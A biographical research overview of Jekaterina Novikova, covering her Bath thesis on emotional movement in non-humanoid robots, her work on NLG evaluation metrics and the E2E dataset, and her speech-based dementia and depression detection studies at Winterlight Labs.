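# Jekaterina Novikova: career and research, from robot expression to recording AI failures

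## Career outline and the Bath doctorate on robot body language

Jekaterina Novikova is a computer scientist who first studied how robots move, and later studied computer-written text, speech as a sign of illness, and how AI systems fail. After a doctorate at the University of Bath in England, Novikova did research at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. Novikova then worked in Toronto at Winterlight Labs, a company that assesses cognitive health from speech and that later became part of Cambridge Cognition. Novikova next became Science Lead of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a US nonprofit that records AI failures, and is now a principal AI scientist at Vanguard, the US investment company.

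| Dates | Place | Work | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2013 to February 2016 | University of Bath | Doctorate in computer science | First paper with a Bath supervisor; date on the thesis |
| By August 2016 to about 2018 | Heriot-Watt University | Research on generated text and talking robots | Joint papers with Heriot-Watt staff |
| About 2018 to 2023 or later | Winterlight Labs | Director of Machine Learning | Papers on speech, dementia and depression |
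| By May 2025 | ARVA | Science Lead | Joint paper on consistency in language models |
| Current post | Vanguard | Principal AI scientist | No firm start date |

Most of these dates are ranges because they are based on publications, which appear months after the work. According to *Jekaterina Novikova*, an entry in the computer science database dblp, Novikova's first preprint with Oliver Lemon and Verena Rieser dates from August 2016. Both belonged to the group described in *What we do*, by the Interaction Lab at Heriot-Watt University. The first preprint with Frank Rudzicz, who co-wrote much of the early dementia research, dates from May 2018. Papers with Rieser kept appearing until 2020, so the publications from the two periods overlap, and 2018 is only the most likely year for the move to Toronto.

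Sources also differ on the date of the doctorate. An undated speaker biography from MLconf, a conference organiser, gives 2015. The thesis, *Designing Emotionally Expressive Behaviour* (Novikova, 2016), is dated February 2016, and the university records 2016 as the year of the award.

### Basic concepts

Most of Novikova's work after Bath concerns language. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict words, and can then classify texts or write new ones. Natural language generation (NLG) means producing text by computer, for example turning a list of a restaurant's attributes into a sentence describing it.

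Developers of natural language generation (NLG) systems need to know how good their systems' sentences are. They can ask people to score each sentence, say from 1 to 5 for how natural it sounds, but this takes time and money, and raters disagree. The alternative is an automatic metric, a formula that scores a text, usually by comparing it with one that a human wrote. A metric costs almost nothing to run, but it is useful only if its scores agree with people's ratings.

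One way to check that is rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two scores put the same items in the same order. Spearman's common version, for n items with no ties, equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If people rank four sentences 1, 2, 3, 4 and a metric ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

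### The robots and their movements

In her Bath thesis, Novikova asked whether people can read a robot's internal state from the way it moves, using human ratings of a robot throughout. She was interested in teamwork, because a person working beside a robot cannot see whether it is making progress or is stuck, whereas people and animals show this through posture and gesture. Leon Watts supervised the research, Joanna Bryson co-supervised it, and Tetsunari Inamura supervised an internship.

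Neither robot looked human. E4 was a small Lego machine that could drive forwards and backwards, tilt its upper body, and move its neck, hands and eyebrows together. Sphero is a commercial ball about the size of a baseball that can roll, spin and vibrate but has no face or limbs.

People judged the robots by picking an emotion from a list and by filling in the Self-Assessment Manikin, a questionnaire made up of cartoon figures. Its three scales are valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the state is), arousal (how calm or excited) and dominance (how much in control). The dominance scale is there to distinguish fear from anger, since both are unpleasant and agitated.

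Two exploratory studies with E4 came first. In one, 27 people looked at photographs of its poses, and in the other, 28 people at a university open day watched it move. Novikova measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa stayed below 0.2 for every emotion in the photographs but reached 0.50 for fear in live movement. The open-day visitors also predicted what the robot would do next, and kappa for these predictions never rose above 0.13.

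A robot's expression helps a co-worker only if it reflects something happening inside the robot. Novikova therefore also designed a control program, published in 2013 with Swen Gaudl and Bryson, that treats emotional states as ranked drives. A state can interrupt the robot's current action and trigger the matching expression. E4 ran the program as a proof of concept. In the main rating studies, people watched recorded clips so that everyone saw the same movement.

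Those clips followed a design scheme that drew on research into animal behaviour and on Laban movement analysis, a system that originated in dance. Novikova and Watts (2014), in *A Design Model of Emotional Body Expressions in Non-humanoid Robots*, described each expression by a handful of parameters:

- approach or avoidance: whether the robot moves towards or away from something, or makes itself larger or smaller;
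- energy: the average power of the motors;
- intensity: whether movements start suddenly or smoothly;
- duration: how long the expression lasts;
- frequency: how many times per second the hands move.

They programmed E4 to express five emotions and showed the clips to 34 people, who chose among seven answers, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Some clips showed the expression alone, while others included an event that either fitted the emotion or clashed with it. For happiness, the fitting event was the robot finishing its task, and the clashing event was its blocks falling and scattering.

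| Emotion | Direction | Motor power | Duration | Hand movements per second | Recognised, no event | Recognised, fitting event | Recognised, clashing event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Avoidance | 100% | 0.63 s | 1.59 | 44% | 59% | 35% |
| Anger | Approach | 75% | 2.58 s | 0.78 | 38% | 59% | 48% |
| Happiness | Approach | 67% | 3.33 s | 0.60 | 50% | 100% | 34% |
| Surprise | Avoidance | 75% | 1.00 s | 1.00 | 47% | 88% | 47% |
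| Sadness | Mixed | 27% | 12.0 s | 0.17 | 9% | 12% | 12% |

Viewers recognised four of the five emotions at rates above chance even without an event. They did not recognise sadness above chance in any condition, and most often took it for surprise. Novikova suggests that a still pose conveys sadness better than a movement does, since 41% had recognised it in a photograph.

### What the surroundings add

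The thesis gives slightly different figures for the same 34 people. Recognition of happiness was 53% without an event, 94% with a fitting one and 35% with a clashing one. Despite these large differences, Novikova lists the "insignificant role of the context" among the main findings, because that finding is based on a different measurement.

The claim about context comes from the rating scales. If a clip with both an expression and an event scores about the same as the expression alone, but differently from the event alone, the movement has overridden the event. Arousal ratings followed this pattern for happiness and anger with both kinds of event, for sadness with the fitting event, and for surprise with the clashing one. Valence could not be tested this way because viewers rated every event as neutral when the robot did not react to it. The dominance tests mostly found no usable difference.

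A robot's movement determines how excited it seems, while the emotion people name depends heavily on what has just happened. But when E4 did not react to an event, viewers rarely picked the intended emotion more often than chance. Novikova recommends that designers who want to convey a particular emotion pair the movement with a fitting situation.

### From the Lego robot to the ball

A general scheme should also work on a robot with a very different body. In *It's Not the Way You Look, It's How You Move*, Novikova, Ren and Watts (2015) had 59 people rate video clips of E4 or Sphero. In the thesis, the groups are 34 people for E4 and 20 for Sphero, a total of 54, and the E4 group matches the 2014 study's group in size and ages. Novikova and colleagues expanded the scheme to 23 parameters and scored each robot by how many it could perform, giving E4 19 and Sphero 12.5.

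When the events fitted the emotion, 80% of participants recognised fear in the ball, compared with 56% in the Lego robot, E4. Recognition of happiness fell from 94% with E4 to 53% with the ball, and surprise from 85% to 50%, though both remained well above chance. Anger fell from 51% to 5%, possibly because E4 had shown it by thrusting its head at an obstacle, which a ball cannot do.

The effects of single parameters were partly the same on the two robots. On both, high energy made the expression seem more excited (higher arousal), less pleasant (lower valence) and less in control (lower dominance). Average arousal was 0.88 for high energy and -0.19 for low, on a scale from -2 to 2. Avoidance lowered valence and dominance on both robots. Sudden movement raised arousal on both, but its effect on dominance depended on the robot. Novikova therefore reports only partial support for the hypothesis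 that a robot's form makes no difference.

It is hard to say which parameter produced the effect, because each emotion was a fixed combination of them. In E4's clips, fear had the highest energy and frequency, and sadness had the lowest of both. In the 34-person study, the statistical results for energy and frequency are nearly identical, down to the decimals. The data show that the combinations differ, and a designer could reuse them, but it remains unknown what would happen if someone changed the energy without changing the frequency.

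### Better understood or better liked?

Novikova also had people rate E4 on five-point scales, comparing their attitudes when it responded to an event with an emotional expression and when it did not. When it expressed happiness, its likeability score rose from 3.23 to 4.16. Likeability also rose with fear, sadness and surprise, but not with anger. The score for intelligence rose with all five emotions, and rose most with fear, from 2.44 to 3.63.

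Results were weaker on other scales of perceived intelligence. Fear, happiness and sadness made no reliable difference to how responsible or sensible the robot seemed. The thesis lists nearly identical test results for these two scales, although their averages differ, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

Such ratings do not necessarily mean that people understood the robot better. Only 12% of viewers recognised sadness, which is below chance, yet the sad robot scored higher than the unexpressive one for being liked (3.59 against 3.00) and for intelligence (3.56 against 2.84). About half recognised anger, but it did not make the robot more liked. People can evidently like a robot whose emotion they have misread. The comparison also favoured the expressive robot because the other one did not react to its surroundings. A robot that backs away from a falling block may look intelligent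 just because it has detected the block.

Viewers' answers to questions about the robot's work are better evidence of understanding. In clips where the robot had completed its task, viewers were surer of its success when its expression matched the outcome (4.20 out of 5) than when it showed no expression (3.82) or a mismatched one (3.81). They also thought a robot slightly more likely to continue its task after an approaching movement (2.81) than after an avoiding one (2.59). Together with the poor predictions in the open-day study, these results suggest that the movements were of some help in judging how the work had gone but of little use for predicting the robot's next action.

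Novikova notes that E4 could not perform every movement in the scheme, so some parameters, such as changes of tempo, went untested on it. She also notes that the expressivity score counts all parameters equally, although some may carry more emotional meaning than others. In the closing chapter, she leaves four topics for future research: other robot forms, the weighting of the parameters, people's own emotional reactions, and long-term contact with a robot. She also cautions, on ethical grounds, that people may credit a robot that seems to have feelings with moral judgement and rely on it for protection it cannot give. For this reason she wanted expressive robots to remain visibly mechanical.

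The thesis also leaves out actual collaboration, in which a person and a robot carry out a task together. Two 2015 papers with Watts and Inamura, listed in dblp, study it, one of them in a simulated environment.

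## Heriot-Watt: testing whether automatic scores match human judgements of text

After her Bath thesis on robot movement, Novikova studied computer-generated text. Her papers from 2016 to 2018 list her at the Interaction Lab at Heriot-Watt University, the group of Oliver Lemon and Verena Rieser. Ondřej Dušek, who had built one of the text generators used in the experiments, co-wrote most of the work. In *Data-driven Natural Language Generation*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017) named two obstacles to the commercial use of systems that learn to write from examples: too little good training data and no reliable automatic way to score the output.

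### Pictures instead of lists of facts

A system of this kind learns from examples that each pair a meaning representation with a sentence. The meaning representation is a structured list of facts, such as a restaurant's name, food and price range, and the sentence is written by a person to express those facts. Developers often pay crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write the sentences. But a worker who reads "familyFriendly[yes]" tends to write "family friendly", so the examples sound alike.

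Novikova, Lemon and Rieser (2016), in *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data*, tested whether pictures would prevent this. They prepared 75 meaning representations with three, five or eight facts each. Some workers saw the facts as a list, while others saw them as icons on a city map, where a riverside restaurant's icon appeared by the river. The 134 workers were paid two cents a page and wrote 1,410 texts. The researchers dropped the picture-based texts by the 13 people who had worked with both formats, which left 744 texts written from lists and 498 from pictures. Other crowdworkers then rated these texts from 1 to 6.

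| Average rating for | Informativeness | Naturalness | Phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts from lists | 4.28 | 4.09 | 4.01 |
| Texts from pictures | 4.51 | 4.43 | 4.40 |

The differences are statistically significant but modest. The gain of around 0.5 points given in the paper's abstract applies only to the longest inputs. With eight facts, the phrasing score rose from 3.98 to 4.53. The tests also treat every text as independent, although many came from the same person, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger than reported.

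One worker, given a list of facts, wrote "Loch Fyne is a family friendly restaurant serving cheap Japanese food". Another, given the matching picture, wrote that the restaurant "caters for everyone, including families with small children". Yet an automatic measure of similarity to the original facts gave texts from lists a higher score (0.82) than texts from pictures (0.62). It rated the similarity of "cheap" and "low price" at only 0.36, so workers scored lower for the varied wording that the pictures had produced.

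### The E2E restaurant dataset

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017) then used the same collection method for a much larger set, released in *The E2E Dataset*. It has 50,602 pairs of restaurant facts and human texts, with about eight different texts for each set of facts. The two older restaurant datasets they compared it with had 5,192 and 404 pairs. E2E stands for "end-to-end", meaning that a system learns to turn facts directly into sentences, without anyone having to mark which words express which fact.

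Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, corrected the dataset's size to 51,426 pairs and 6,039 sets of facts. They also corrected the 2017 paper's description of pictures as the method of collection, since workers had seen pictures for only 20% of the data. The dataset is therefore not a large-scale test of the picture method. Pictures were expensive to make at scale, and workers who used them more often left out facts that are hard to draw, such as whether a place is a restaurant or a pub.

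When the researchers checked 50 pairs by hand, 20 of the texts left out or added information. In 2017 they presented this as a useful challenge, because a system would have to learn which facts are worth mentioning. By 2019 they called it noise, and most of the systems built on the data tried to mention every fact. Other researchers later revised the data, for example in *E2E Refined Dataset* (2022).

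### Twenty-one metrics against human ratings

Even with better data, developers need a way to tell whether the output is good. Up to 60% of NLG research published between 2012 and 2015 relied on automatic metrics. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), Novikova, Dušek, Amanda Cercas Curry and Rieser compared 21 of these metrics with human ratings.

Eleven of the metrics were word-based, and nearly all of these compared a system's sentence with references, which are sentences people had written for the same facts. The best known is BLEU, which counts how many of the system's words, and sequences of up to four words, also occur in a reference, and lowers the score of sentences that are too short. The other ten metrics needed no reference and measured things like sentence length, readability, spelling errors and how easily a grammar program could analyse the sentence.

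Scoring text by word overlap can favour a false sentence over a correct one. One reference in the data is "X is a moderately priced restaurant in X", where each X stands for a name or a place. Suppose one system writes "X in X offers meals at mid-range prices", which is correct, and another writes "X is an expensive restaurant in X", which is false. The false sentence shares more words with the reference.

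| Sentence | Words shared with the reference | Word pairs shared |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: "X in X offers meals at mid-range prices" | 3 of 8 | 1 of 7 |
| False: "X is an expensive restaurant in X" | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 |

The false sentence scores higher on both counts. A second human reference with the words "mid-range prices" would raise the correct one's score, but nobody can collect every acceptable wording. In a similar real case from the study, a system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", while the reference was "the donatello has internet". Human raters gave the system's sentence 6 out of 6, but the overlap metrics, converted to the same scale, averaged 1.4.

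To see how common such failures were, the researchers collected 2,460 sentences from three systems. RNNLG was a neural network that kept track of the facts it had already expressed. Dušek's TGen planned the structure of a sentence, then used rules to word it. LOLS learnt by imitating human texts, with BLEU as part of its training target. The facts came from three datasets that predate E2E: BAGEL and SFRest, which describe restaurants, and SFHotel, which describes hotels. Three crowdworkers rated each sentence from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and quality. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the median rating and each metric.

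| Dataset | Sentences | Agreement among raters | Strongest correlation, word-based metrics | Strongest correlation, other metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 404 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| SFHotel | 875 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| SFRest | 1,181 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The correlations in the table are absolute values, and each is the highest for any metric on any one system and any one rating. Agreement is the intra-class correlation, which is 1 when raters agree completely and about 0 when their ratings have nothing in common. It was 0.45 over all the data.

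The highest positive correlation, 0.33, was between the number of words per sentence and how informative raters found TGen's sentences on BAGEL. Raters also found the longer sentences slightly less natural, and the link between length and informativeness was much weaker on the other datasets, so sentence length is a poor measure of good writing. BLEU's correlation on the same sentences was nearly as high, at 0.30, when it counted only single words.

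In an easier test, Novikova and her co-authors also checked whether a metric's scores ranked two systems' sentences for the same facts as people had, including ties. The metrics matched people's rankings between 30.6% and 49.8% of the time, depending on the data and the type of rating, while random scores matched them between 25.4% and 44.5% of the time.

### Bad sentences and whole systems

The metrics matched human ratings more closely for bad sentences than for good ones. Among sentences that people had rated 1 or 2 for informativeness, most word-based metrics had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5 with the ratings, compared with less than 0.2 among all other sentences. The researchers concluded that metrics can help developers find cases where a system fails.

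This is plausible, but the correlations don't fully support it. A correlation within the bad group measures whether a metric can distinguish a 1 from a 2, while a developer would rather know whether it can distinguish a 2 from a 5. The pattern also depends on what raters were asked to judge. It was weaker for naturalness and almost disappeared for quality, where ten of the eleven word-based metrics had correlations of 0.08 or less among the bad sentences, according to the paper's appendix.

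Metrics also seemed more dependable for comparing whole systems, because errors on single sentences partly cancel out in an average. In all three datasets, the system with more word overlap also had the higher average rating for informativeness. But these are only three comparisons, and the difference in ratings on BAGEL was too small to be reliable. Overlap did not predict quality ratings in the same way, since on BAGEL LOLS had more overlap than TGen but a lower average quality rating, 4.54 against 4.77.

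Earlier research had produced both stronger and weaker results. In 2009, for instance, Ehud Reiter and Anja Belz reported a correlation of 0.96 between one metric and human ratings of computer-written weather forecasts. How useful a metric is evidently depends on the kind of text and on whether it is used to judge sentences or systems.

### Could the ratings be at fault?

Low correlations may reflect unreliable ratings rather than bad metrics, because unreliable ratings limit how well any metric can correlate with them. A rough correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Using the agreement of 0.45 as the reliability raises the top correlation from 0.33 to about 0.49. If 0.45 describes a single rater, the median of three is more reliable, and the corrected figure is closer to 0.39. Either would count as a moderate correlation rather than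 a weak one.

The top result is even more uncertain. Raters' agreement on informativeness in BAGEL was only 0.16, and with agreement that low the same calculation gives anything from 0.55 to 0.82. The BAGEL ratings are too noisy to show how good the metrics were there.

Disagreement among raters is a weaker explanation for the low correlations on SFHotel. Its raters agreed best, at 0.50, yet no metric had a correlation above 0.20 with their ratings, and the correction raises this only to about 0.3. The lack of variation in the ratings may matter more here, because correlation requires variation and most of the sentences were fine. People rated 79% of all outputs 5 or 6 for informativeness, and no more than 7% received low ratings. On SFHotel the two systems averaged 5.47 and 5.27 out of 6. When nearly every rating is a 5 or a 6, there is little for a metric to predict except raters' arbitrary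 choices between the two. Novikova and her co-authors suggest that the shortage of bad sentences may explain the low overall correlations.

So the exact figure of 0.33 should not carry much weight. The practical advice still holds, because a developer choosing between two decent sentences is in the situation where the metrics did worst. The Donatello example does not depend on a correlation.

### A better way to ask people

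Unreliable human ratings may have been part of the problem, and *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) proposed a way to collect better ones. It builds on magnitude estimation, in which a rater sees a reference sentence with a fixed score, say 100, and gives 200 to a sentence that seems twice as good and 50 to one that seems half as good. RankME also has the rater score several systems' sentences side by side, so that the scores rank them against each other.

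The test used 100 sentences from each of three systems, with three raters per sentence. Compared with a six-point scale, RankME raised agreement on naturalness from 0.12 to 0.42 and on quality from 0.41 to 0.68. Agreement on informativeness rose only from 0.78 to 0.82.

These gains appeared only when each question was a separate task. When raters answered all three questions at once, RankME's agreement on quality was just 0.10. Separate tasks also stopped raters from giving naturalness and quality much the same score. On the six-point scale, the correlation between the two fell from 0.54 to about zero once raters judged naturalness on its own, without seeing the facts. In the 2017 metrics study, where raters scored everything together, that correlation was 0.81, so the two ratings probably measured the same thing.

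### The E2E challenge

An open competition used both the restaurant data and the rating method. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2018) first reported it in *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge*. Seventeen institutions submitted 62 systems. Crowdworkers used RankME to compare 20 main entries and the organisers' baseline, a newer version of TGen, at a total cost of $314.

This was a much larger test of whether metrics can rank whole systems, and they did not do well. TUDA, an entry that filled in handwritten templates, came 14th of 21 on the average of five overlap metrics but had the second-highest human score for quality. The Zhang entry came seventh on the metrics and 19th for quality. Dušek and colleagues report that every correlation between an overlap metric and human judgements was below 0.2. The metrics were not useless, since the overall winner, a neural system called Slug, did well on both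 them and the human ratings. Still, the competition weakens the 2017 paper's claim that metrics are reliable for comparing systems.

The human results also show why one score is not enough. The entry Sheff2 came first for naturalness and last for quality. It wrote short, fluent sentences that left out facts, and crowdworkers judged that only 26% of them expressed the input fully and correctly. Neural systems with no way to check that a sentence included every fact generally ranked near the bottom for quality.

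### Conversations with a robot

Novikova also continued to work with robots. She says she programmed a humanoid robot that talks with customers in shops. In a 2017 paper listed in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, Novikova, Christian Dondrup, Ioannis Papaioannou and Lemon studied what people thought of a robot after a spoken conversation with it. People whose faces showed more happiness liked the robot better, while ratings of its intelligence correlated with features of the dialogue, such as how many turns the person took. These are correlations, so they do not show what caused the ratings.

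### From word overlap to language models as judges

The Edinburgh results come from small systems that each learnt one narrow task, in some cases from a few hundred sentences. Some of these systems failed badly, and one output was just "i but i" repeated. Large language models seldom write anything like that, so the cases where overlap metrics were most useful are now rare.

Researchers first replaced word matching with metrics such as BERTScore and MoverScore, which use a language model to compare meanings, so that "cheap" and "low price" can count as similar. They then asked a language model for the score directly. According to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two studies from 2023 established this approach. Zheng and colleagues showed that capable models can judge other models' answers at scale, though with systematic biases. G-Eval, which gives GPT-4 explicit criteria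 and a form to fill in, agreed with people better than earlier metrics and needed no human-written reference text. Novikova had worked towards the same goal in 2017 with Dušek and Rieser, using a small neural network that predicted a sentence's quality from the input facts alone.

Language models are much better judges than BLEU, but their reliability is uneven. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) covers 37 models with five sets of instructions, and concludes that the best combinations are a workable alternative to people for basic checks of quality and security. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison with human exam graders, in which only the largest models agreed reasonably well with people, and even these tended to mark too generously. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource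 Languages* (2026) reviews work on other languages, including one study in which a model judge matched human ratings better than BERTScore and several other metrics did. In another, model judges were generally worse than human annotators, especially at cultural common sense.

Some of the 2017 findings also apply to language models used as judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) points out that a judge's reliability still varies with the dataset, the property it scores and the kind of human rating used for comparison. A judge can agree well with people on average and still make errors on individual texts. Human references are also still valuable. In *RAVEL* (2026), a test on 200 writing tasks, a good reference text improved the model judge's agreement with people more than any other part of the instructions.

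Model judges also have faults that word counting did not. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes three: a judge may favour an answer because of its position in the list, because it is long, or because the judge wrote it. To find out whether a judge is good enough for a particular job, a developer must compare it with human ratings, which are the expense the judge was supposed to save. The paper's method reduces that expense by choosing which texts people should rate. Across 15 datasets, it needed 32.5% fewer human ratings than random selection.

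## Winterlight Labs: detecting dementia and depression from speech and text

In Toronto, Novikova moved from studying computer-generated text to studying signs of illness in human speech. Her employer, Winterlight Labs, began in 2015 as a University of Toronto spin-out with software for analysing speech, and later added a system for checking the quality of clinical interviews, according to Cambridge Cognition (2023), the British company that bought it.

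Novikova probably joined in 2018 and became Director of Machine Learning, the title in her MLconf biography. After the sale, she was Director of Machine Learning Research at Cambridge Cognition and led a group working on language technology for healthcare, according to her profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks.

Cambridge Cognition announced its purchase of Winterlight on 11 January 2023. The price was £7 million in cash and stock, according to pharmaphorum's *Cambridge Cognition buys vocal biomarker firm Winterlight*. Winterlight had 28 staff, and Canadian Healthcare Technology (2023), in *Winterlight Labs acquired by Cambridge Cognition*, reported annual revenue of £1 million and a loss before tax of £2.1 million.

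### From a picture to a prediction

Most of the dementia studies follow the same steps:

1. A participant describes a picture, usually "Cookie Theft", a drawing of a kitchen where a boy steals cookies while the sink overflows.
2. A trained transcriber types out the recording, including fillers such as "um".
3. Software measures features of the sound, the vocabulary, the grammar and the content.
4. A classifier, trained on speakers with a known diagnosis, estimates whether the new speaker has the condition.

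One useful feature is how often a speaker uses pronouns instead of nouns. Someone who says "he is taking it" instead of "the boy is taking a cookie" uses pronouns for both nouns. In one set of recordings, pronouns made up 35% of all nouns and pronouns among people with Alzheimer's disease and 23% among healthy people. The patients also named fewer different things in the picture.

These figures come from *To BERT or Not To BERT* (Balagopalan, Eyre and colleagues, 2020), on which Novikova was the last of four authors. The researchers measured 509 features: 297 of vocabulary and grammar, 187 of sound and 25 of picture content. At the usual 5% threshold, 87 features differed between patients and healthy speakers, but about 25 would do so by chance alone. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, 13 remained, none of them features of sound.

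### BERT against hand-built features

The study compared this approach with BERT, a 2018 language model that turns text into numbers and needs no list of features. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, meaning they continued its training on transcripts labelled with the speaker's diagnosis. It did not use the audio.

The data came from the ADReSS challenge, a research competition, and covered 156 English speakers, 78 with Alzheimer's disease and 78 without, matched for age and sex. The researchers trained their models on 108 speakers and tested them on the other 48. They also cross-validated on the 108, training on nine tenths and testing on the remaining tenth, in rotation.

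| Method | Accuracy in cross-validation | Accuracy on new speakers | Correct out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge organisers' baseline | – | 62.5% | 30 |
| Naive Bayes, 80 features | 75.0% | 72.9% | 35 |
| Random forest, 50 features | 73.8% | 75.0% | 36 |
| Neural network, 10 features | 76.2% | 77.1% | 37 |
| Support vector machine, 10 features | 79.6% | 81.3% | 39 |
| BERT | 81.8% | 83.3% | 40 |

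BERT classified one more test speaker correctly than the best feature-based classifier, a support vector machine. BERT recognised 21 of the 24 patients and the support vector machine recognised 20, while both recognised 19 of the 24 healthy speakers. The difference in cross-validation was not statistically significant. With only 48 test speakers, BERT's accuracy of 83.3% is compatible with a true figure between about 70% and 91%. A longer version published in 2021, which Novikova lists in *Recent publications*, again found no significant difference between the two approaches.

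One advantage of these features is that a clinician can inspect them. The researchers also used them to estimate each speaker's score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and thinking. The typical error on new speakers was 4.56 points. The usual bands for mild and moderate disease each span only six points, so an error of that size can easily put a patient in the wrong band.

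### Adding what BERT had missed

If BERT and the features capture different information, combining them should help. In *Augmenting BERT Carefully with Underrepresented Linguistic Features*, Balagopalan and Novikova (2020) first looked for gaps in what BERT represents. They used probing, in which a small neural network tries to predict a property of a sentence using only BERT's internal numbers for that sentence. If the network fails, those numbers probably do not represent the property well.

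The probes did well on sentence length (93%), on whether two neighbouring words had been swapped (85%) and on the main parts of a sentence (81%). They did badly on the depth of the grammatical tree (36%) and on which words the sentence contained (22%). The scores are not strictly comparable because the tasks probably differ in their number of possible answers. The paper describes the word task as a yes-or-no question, but 22% would be far below chance for such a question.

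The researchers then gave the classifier 119 extra features, 117 of them about grammar and two about whether a sentence mentioned things in the picture. They used 473 picture descriptions from DementiaBank, an older and larger collection, split into about 5,100 sentences. The classifier judged each sentence separately, which is harder than judging a whole description.

| Input | Accuracy | Patients' sentences recognised | Healthy speakers' sentences recognised |
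|---|---|---|---|
| Extra features only | 63% | 64% | 62% |
| BERT only | 71% | 62% | 79% |
| BERT and extra features | 76% | 63% | 86% |

Nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms, and the combined model was hardly better at recognising the patients. Balagopalan and Novikova do not state whether they kept each speaker's sentences together when they divided the data. If they separated them, the model could have gained some accuracy by learning the habits of individual speakers.

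### Altered transcripts

A medical classifier should be robust, meaning that harmless changes to its input don't affect its answers. It should also react when a change removes real signs of illness. Novikova tested both properties in *Robustness and Sensitivity of BERT Models Predicting Alzheimer's Disease from Text* (2021), a paper she wrote alone. She fine-tuned BERT on the ADReSS training transcripts, then altered the 48 test transcripts.

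Some alterations kept the meaning, with the texts translated into German and back, or 10% to 90% of the words replaced with synonyms or with words that a program identified as similar. Other alterations removed clinically useful information, such as fillers or the words for people, places, objects and actions in the picture.

| Change to the transcripts | Accuracy | Patients recognised, of 24 | Healthy speakers recognised, of 24 |
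|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 19 | 21 |
| Translated into German and back | 75% | 18 | 18 |
| 40% of words replaced with synonyms | 75% | 20 | 16 |
| 40% of words replaced with similar words | 81% | 21 | 18 |
| Fillers removed | 83% | 19 | 21 |
| Words for objects removed | 75% | 22 | 14 |
| All four kinds of content words removed | 81% | 23 | 16 |

Novikova concluded that BERT is robust to natural variation but not sensitive enough to the loss of clinical information. Removing fillers changed nothing, which is surprising because the 2021 comparison of BERT with features had found that BERT gave extra weight to pauses and fillers. Evidently, a model can give weight to a word without its final answer depending on it.

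The rest of the conclusion is less well supported. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by about as much as removing content words did, and neither drop was statistically significant. Novikova interprets the small drop as robustness to synonyms but as a lack of sensitivity to missing content words. With only 48 speakers, the study can't rule out an effect in either case.

Accuracy also doesn't show how the predictions changed. With all the content words removed, the model classed more people as ill, including five more of the healthy speakers. This is reasonable, since the descriptions had lost their content. But the scores for the unaltered transcripts match those in *To BERT or Not To BERT* with patients and healthy speakers swapped. The model may have been retrained, or one paper may have switched the labels, in which case the model had classed more people as healthy.

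Novikova also reports that the model misclassified healthy women more often than healthy men. When words were replaced with synonyms, the gap averaged 14 percentage points. She attributes the gap to gender bias in BERT itself, but the test set had only 13 healthy women and 11 healthy men, and repeatedly altering their texts does not make that sample larger.

### Errors in speech recognition

Human transcribers are slow and expensive, so a commercial product is likely to use automatic speech recognition (ASR). *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova, 2020) examines how ASR errors affect a diagnosis. The researchers used a small neural network with 507 features instead of BERT, and DementiaBank recordings of 117 people with Alzheimer's disease and 93 healthy people.

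They first added artificial errors to accurate transcripts, altering 20%, 40% or 60% of the words. At 40%, deleting words lowered the F1 score by more than 10%, compared with 6.3% for replacing words and 2.8% for inserting them. (F1 combines the share of patients a model finds with the share of people it flags who are patients.) Deletions did the most damage because they break up the grammar of a sentence, and the classifier relied heavily on grammatical features. An earlier study by Novikova and colleagues also found that changes in grammatical features harmed classification more than changes in vocabulary features, even though altering the text changed the vocabulary features more.

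Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.0% with a real speech recogniser. More than half of the recogniser's errors on these recordings were omitted words, so the researchers recommend tuning such systems to avoid omissions, even if this causes other errors.

Background noise had less predictable effects. In 2022 Novikova tested 15 types of noise on models that classify the audio itself, and some types raised accuracy by up to 4.8%.

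### Behavioural tests for depression models

Novikova applied the same idea to depression in *DECK* (Novikova and Shkaruta, 2022), a set of 23 tests. Each test changes a text in a specific way and defines how a sound model should respond. Novikova and Shkaruta ran the tests on three related models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which they had trained on two sets of tweets and on transcripts of 189 clinical interviews.

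Two tests swapped "he" and "she", which should not change the model's answer. RoBERTa's answer stayed the same in at least 96.7% of cases. The researchers note that this does not prove the model is free of gender bias in general.

Four tests changed how often a writer uses "I" and "me", because depressed people tend to use these words more. The tests replaced "I" with "they", "he" or "she" in texts by people without depression, and did the reverse in texts by depressed people. The models passed about as often as they classified unaltered texts correctly, and Novikova and Shkaruta infer that the models rely on these pronouns. The tests cannot show this, because every change made the right answer more obvious, so a model that ignored pronouns would get the same result.

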